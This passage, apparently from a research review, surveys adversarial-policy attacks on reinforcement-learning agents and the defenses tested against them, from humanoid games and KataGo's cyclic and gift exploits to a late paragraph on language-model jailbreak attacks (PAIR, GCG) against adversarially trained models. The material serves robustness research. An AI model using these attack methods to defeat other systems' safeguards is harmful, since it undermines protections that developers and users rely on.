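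Bui and colleagues also included normal opponents in the retraining, but this did not always prevent forgetting. The retrained runners did at least as well against the normal blocker as the original runner did. But in Sumo Ants, the victim's win rate against its normal opponent fell from 44% to between 24% and 33%, depending on the attack.

### Why the hardened victim needs its own attacker

Pavel Czempin and Gleave pointed out in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that Guo and colleagues had tested their retrained victims only against adversaries trained on the original victims, and had not trained a new adversary against a retrained victim. In the results above, Wu's and Bui's retrained victims also faced only adversaries trained on the original victims.

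In the 2019 experiment, Gleave's fine-tuned runner won 89% of its games against the adversary used in its fine-tuning, but lost 88% to a new adversary trained specifically against it. In tests comparable to the first, Guo's retrained runner avoided defeat in 93% of games and Wu's won more than 95%. These scores don't show that either runner would have done better than Gleave's against a new adversary trained to beat it.

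The victims' low scores are more informative, because an adversary's high win rate sets a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, whichever version of the victim the adversary trained against. The StarCraft II victim that lost 96% of its games to Guo's adversary has an exploitability of at least 96%.

The right test depends on which version of the victim the attacker can train against. If the attacker can play the retrained victim millions of times, as Gleave's attack requires, the defender should repeat the attack before trusting the defense. If the attacker can practise only on an older version, Guo's and Bui's tests are closer to the real threat, and the retrained victims' scores are more reassuring.

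Czempin and Gleave suggest that fine-tuning against one adversary may only move the victim from one local equilibrium to another, where it can handle that adversary but not the next one. This would explain why fine-tuning failed when the attacker could start again. They conjecture that the victims had faced too few kinds of adversary.

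## Repeated, population and game-theoretic training, 2020 to 2026

After one round of fine-tuning, the runner was still vulnerable to a second adversary, so the obvious next step was to train it against that adversary too and continue alternating between new attacks and fine-tuning.

### Training in bursts

An intern at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI tried this in You Shall Not Pass. The project's code, HumanCompatibleAI's *better-adversarial-defenses*, trains the adversary against a frozen runner, then the runner against a frozen adversary, and so on. These training bursts grow exponentially longer, which gives each side more time to find a good response before its opponent changes. In the main experiments, the runner played half of its games against the normal blocker, as in dual fine-tuning.

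Longer bursts did not make the runner more robust. When the intern played the resulting policies against one another, the wins formed loops, although the narrowest of these wins was only about 54% to 46%. Some blockers won by tripping the runner, and others without touching it.

In one run, the runner faced five adversaries instead of one, and all the policies received a bonus for less predictable actions to encourage exploration. The adversaries found new tricks, such as doing the splits or knocking the runner down with a hand, but this run went worse than the single-adversary run. Its runner lost easily to adversaries from both runs, and its adversaries could not beat the other run's runner. Since both sides were weak, poor training is a more likely explanation than overwhelming adversaries. Each adversary appeared in only about a tenth of the runner's games, and the bonus may have made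 it harder for the runner to balance. Because the project added the extra adversaries and the bonus at the same time, their effects can't be separated.

Each burst attacked the latest runner again, but the final comparison only matched policies from these runs against one another. It did not include a new attack on a finished runner.

Alternating training can fail even if both sides always find a perfect response. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, a paper about a defense of that name, demonstrate this with matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and the victim wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they don't. If the victim shows heads with probability $p$ and the adversary with probability $q$, the victim's average payoff is

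$$(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

Against a victim that mostly shows tails, the adversary's best response is always heads. The retrained victim then always shows heads, the adversary switches to tails, the victim follows, and the cycle repeats. The robust policy is $p=\tfrac12$, but full retraining overshoots it every time. The same team found that repeated retraining did not converge in the robot games either.

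### Training against a population

Czempin and Gleave tested their conjecture about variety in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* by training each victim against $n$ opponents at once. The opponents had the same network design and goal, and differed only in their random starting weights. Training alternated between improving all the opponents against a frozen victim and improving the victim against all the frozen opponents. Each opponent trained for as many timesteps as the victim, so total training took $n+1$ times as many timesteps as the victim's alone.

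Czempin and Gleave used two games much simpler than the humanoid ones. In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. In Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to work it out by watching. Czempin and Gleave re-attacked their defended victims by training three new adversaries against each one, for up to 50 million timesteps, twice as long as the victim had trained.

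In Laser Tag, an adversary needed fewer than 15 million timesteps on average to overtake a victim trained by self-play. Training the victim against 80 opponents nearly doubled the number of timesteps the adversary needed. However, this defense took 81 times 25 million timesteps, or about two billion, and added at most about 15 million to the adversary's training. The benefit of adding opponents also shrank as their number rose from 20 to 80.

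Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained victims on average, but attackers trained against self-play victims got worse after about 20 million timesteps. Czempin and Gleave suggest that attack training was less stable against the self-play victims, so the decline is only weak evidence that self-play is safer against a long attack.

In Simple Push, Czempin and Gleave could also test more cleanly than with the ants whether victims are easier to attack when the opponent controls more of what they observe. The 2019 attack failed in the original game. They then let the players send each other meaningless tokens that had no effect on movement or rewards. The attack worked with 50 or more possible tokens and failed with fewer than 25.

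Two opponents were enough to protect the victim in Simple Push, and 4, 8 or 16 did no better. To beat the victim, an adversary now had to train for at least as many timesteps as the victim had, and even twice as many brought only modest success. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the game has only a handful of broad strategies, so two opponents may cover most of them. The method could still be practical in a complex game if the number of opponents required depends on the number of strategies, but not if it grows with the number of possible states.

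They argue that the extra computation is often tolerable, because a defender usually has more computing power than a casual attacker and may be able to limit how many games the attacker plays against the victim. Limiting games matters a great deal because the defense delayed attackers more than it stopped them.

### Aiming for an equilibrium

PATROL searches for an equilibrium directly. It maintains several policies for each side of the game, two per side in the main experiments, and trains each policy with PPO against its strongest opponent in the other side's group. At the end, it plays all the policies against one another and outputs the best one for each side.

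Guo and colleagues prove that the resulting pair $(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$ approaches an equilibrium, in the sense that for all policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$,

$$V(\pi_1,\pi_2^*)-\varepsilon\;\le\;V(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)\;\le\;V(\pi_1^*,\pi_2)+\varepsilon,$$

where $V$ is the first player's expected total reward. The right-hand inequality is the protection that the first player wants. Whatever the opponent does, the first player's result can fall at most $\varepsilon$ below what it gets against its own training partner, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks with more training games.

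The proof requires a two-player zero-sum game in which both players act at the same time, so it doesn't cover turn-based games such as Go or games with more than two players. It also assumes that the value function is smooth, that a network can approximate it closely, and that the learning rate stays within a bound. Because the proof concerns long-run convergence, it doesn't certify any particular network after a finite amount of training.

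Even an exact equilibrium guarantees a player only the value of the game, which may be low. In You Shall Not Pass, one of PATROL's two players beat the other in 76% of games. If that pair is close to equilibrium, the weaker side would lose about three quarters of its games to a perfect opponent, however well it was trained.

The team then trained new adversaries against the finished victims, using the 2019 attack and Wu's attack. In the four robot games, Pong and StarCraft II, no attack did better on average than the victim's own training partner. Attackers also won less often against PATROL's victims than against self-play victims, except in Sumo Ants, where the difference could be due to chance. In the robot games, adversaries trained against PATROL's victims no longer behaved strangely.

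PATROL's players were also no worse at normal play than players that Guo's team had trained by self-play. In You Shall Not Pass, OpenAI's published agents beat PATROL's players in 13% of games on one side and 32% on the other, and beat the self-play players in 28% and 38%.

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, point out that a defender needs only its own policy to be robust, not the attacker's. In their method, the attacker learns much faster than the victim. In the purest version, the attacker finds a best response before each small change to the victim. A version that needs less computation instead gives the attacker a much larger learning rate than the victim.

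Matching pennies shows why this could help. A victim that shows heads 40% of the time faces an adversary that always shows heads, so the victim moves slightly toward heads. Once the victim passes 50%, the adversary switches to tails and the victim moves slightly back. The victim stays near the robust policy, whereas full retraining would send it from one extreme to the other.

The guarantee concerns the victim's average exploitability over $T$ updates:

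$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{Expl}(\pi_\nu^t)\;\le\;\min_{\pi_\nu}\mathrm{Expl}(\pi_\nu)+\delta.$$

The number of updates needed grows only polynomially as the error $\delta$ shrinks and the game gets larger. Because the bound applies to an average, the algorithm outputs a victim drawn at random from those it produced during training. The proof assumes that the policy is a table with a separate probability for every action in every state, and that the starting states cover the game well enough. A humanoid's positions and velocities vary continuously, so a table can't describe its policy, and the proof doesn't extend to the neural networks in the robot games.

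Liu and colleagues tested the method in Kuhn Poker, a tiny version of poker in which a program can find the worst-case opponent by searching the whole game. The version of the method with a complete best response reached the lowest exploitability. In simulated robot sumo, they had to train a new attacker against each finished victim instead. The attacker trained against the two-speed method's victim did worse than those trained against victims from self-play and two other kinds of training.

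### Nine rounds of defense in Go

The humanoids were clumsy, so a more capable agent might have been harder to exploit. Tony Wang, Gleave and others tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained an adversary that beat the Go program KataGo in 97% of games but lost to amateurs. The adversary lets KataGo surround a group of the adversary's stones, then encircles KataGo's surrounding stones. KataGo does not predict the capture until it can no longer prevent it.

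Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses against this "cyclic" attack. The first was training by KataGo's developer, who since December 2022 had started a small fraction of KataGo's training games from positions that illustrate the attack. The second was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the new victim. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the vulnerability.

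All three failed against new adversaries. The table gives each adversary's win rate and the victim's "visits", a measure of how much it searches before each move. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits. The figure for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defended network | New adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
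|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Same separately trained attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth round's own adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
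| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating board positions then stops it from recapturing. Training this adversary took 6% of the computation used to train its victim. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and from the newer cyclic one to the training data, but another cyclic adversary still beat the May 2024 network.

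Each victim in the nine rounds could beat all the earlier adversaries, because its training data still included games from every round. The rounds therefore did not keep returning to earlier strategies, as play does in matching pennies. But each new adversary found another variation on the cyclic attack, with a different size, location or arrangement of stones. People barely notice these differences and can defend against every version in the same way. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, KataGo's developer cautioned against reading much into the particular variants.

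The defense gave some protection. The separately trained adversary, which used less than 5% as much computation as the victim, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the victims. Tseng and colleagues conclude that protecting a network against a fixed attack takes little computation but finding the attacks takes a lot. They suggest developing attacks that need less computation, so that a victim can practise against many more of them, or letting the victim keep learning while someone attacks it, which would drop the assumption of a frozen victim.

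The transformer also failed, so the original network design is probably not the cause of the vulnerability. The researchers suspect self-play, in which a network faces only an opponent that shares its blind spots. The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether later versions are robust.

### Neutral agents and uncooperative partners, 2025

PATROL resisted new attacks in the games Guo's team designed it for. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested it outside those conditions in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their adversaries are neutral agents that share the victim's surroundings but take no part in its task, such as other vehicles on a highway. These agents earn rewards when the victim suffers damage or takes longer to finish.

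In a StarCraft II scenario, this attack cut an undefended victim's win rate from 100% to 4%. A victim trained with PATROL won 82% of its games under attack, but its win rate fell to 38% after Peng and colleagues retrained the adversaries and changed their number. Because they made both changes at once, it is impossible to know how much of the drop came from retraining. The result doesn't contradict PATROL's theorem, which covers only two-player zero-sum games. Peng and colleagues also tried ordinary retraining in a different scenario. It raised the victim's win rate under attack from 0% to 80% but cut its win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%, the same kind of forgetting that Wu had reported in 2021.

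Cooperative games raise another difficulty. An adversary rewarded for lowering its partner's score can simply refuse to cooperate, which also ruins its own score. The victim can't learn anything from such a partner, because no policy would do well with it. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, therefore require the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner:

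$$\min_{\pi_\alpha} U_\nu(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_\alpha\in\mathrm{BR}(\pi')\ \text{for some }\pi',$$

where $U_\nu$ is the victim's expected reward and $\mathrm{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of best responses to a partner $\pi'$. The adversary may have habits that clash with the victim's, but they must be habits that would work well with someone. In practice the adversary trains to cooperate with an artificial partner, and that partner learns to steer it toward habits that trouble the victim. In a zero-sum game the constraint makes no difference, because hurting the victim is already the adversary's best response to it.

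In the cooking game Overcooked, a pair of self-play agents scored 240, but one of them scored 4.6 when paired with the adversary from this attack. The agent had learned to play with the two cooks moving clockwise around each other, and the adversary moved counterclockwise.

Lauffer and colleagues also attacked defended victims in a game where two players earn rewards by collecting coins of the same color without seeing each other's position. A self-play victim scored 0.98 in training and 0.96 against the attack just described, but only 0.16 against a second attack, which searched for partners with whom the victim did badly but another agent did well. A victim trained with the new method to withstand such partners scored 0.93 in training, 0.85 under the first attack and 0.84 under the second. A victim given ordinary adversarial training scored zero throughout because its training partner had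 sabotaged every game.

Researchers have also applied alternating training to language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training one model to write prompts that elicit harmful answers and another to resist them. New attacks adapted to the finished defender still worked, but less often. The success rate fell from 45% to 7% for PAIR, which writes readable prompts, and from 62% to 25% for GCG, which can add unreadable strings. Training had concentrated on readable prompts, so the proportionally smaller drop for GCG fits the pattern in the game experiments, where protection was strongest against attacks that resembled the training opponents.

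### Tuning the attack to the defense, 2026

A re-attack is a fair test only if the attacker searches well. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested each defended agent against 2,328 learned adversaries that tamper directly with the agent's input. The adversaries were of three types and covered many combinations of training settings. The most damaging 5% of settings for each defense overlapped little with those for other defenses. An attack tuned on one victim can therefore make another victim look more robust than it is.

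This matters for PATROL because Guo's team deliberately used the same attack settings against every victim. That makes the comparison with self-play even-handed, but settings that worked well against the self-play victims may have worked poorly against PATROL. The 2026 study did not involve opponents in a shared game, so it only gives a reason to repeat the experiment with attacks tuned to PATROL.

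Work on humanoids has meanwhile moved to real robots. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) alternated between training a robot's movement policy and training an attacker that disturbed its sensor readings and motor commands at vulnerable moments. The attacker had the same kind of objective as Guo's 2021 attacker. The training made a real Unitree G1 humanoid steadier on difficult terrain, but the attacker interfered with the robot's own controls rather than acting as another player.

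In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents attacked and defended a robot's software. Five attackers and one defender revised their programs over eight generations, in one run with a simulated car and in another with a simulated G1 humanoid. Each defense therefore faced new attacks in the next generation. Some of the defender's revisions worked, but other attacks continued to succeed. By the fifth and sixth generations of the humanoid run, the attackers had begun to target the new defense itself.
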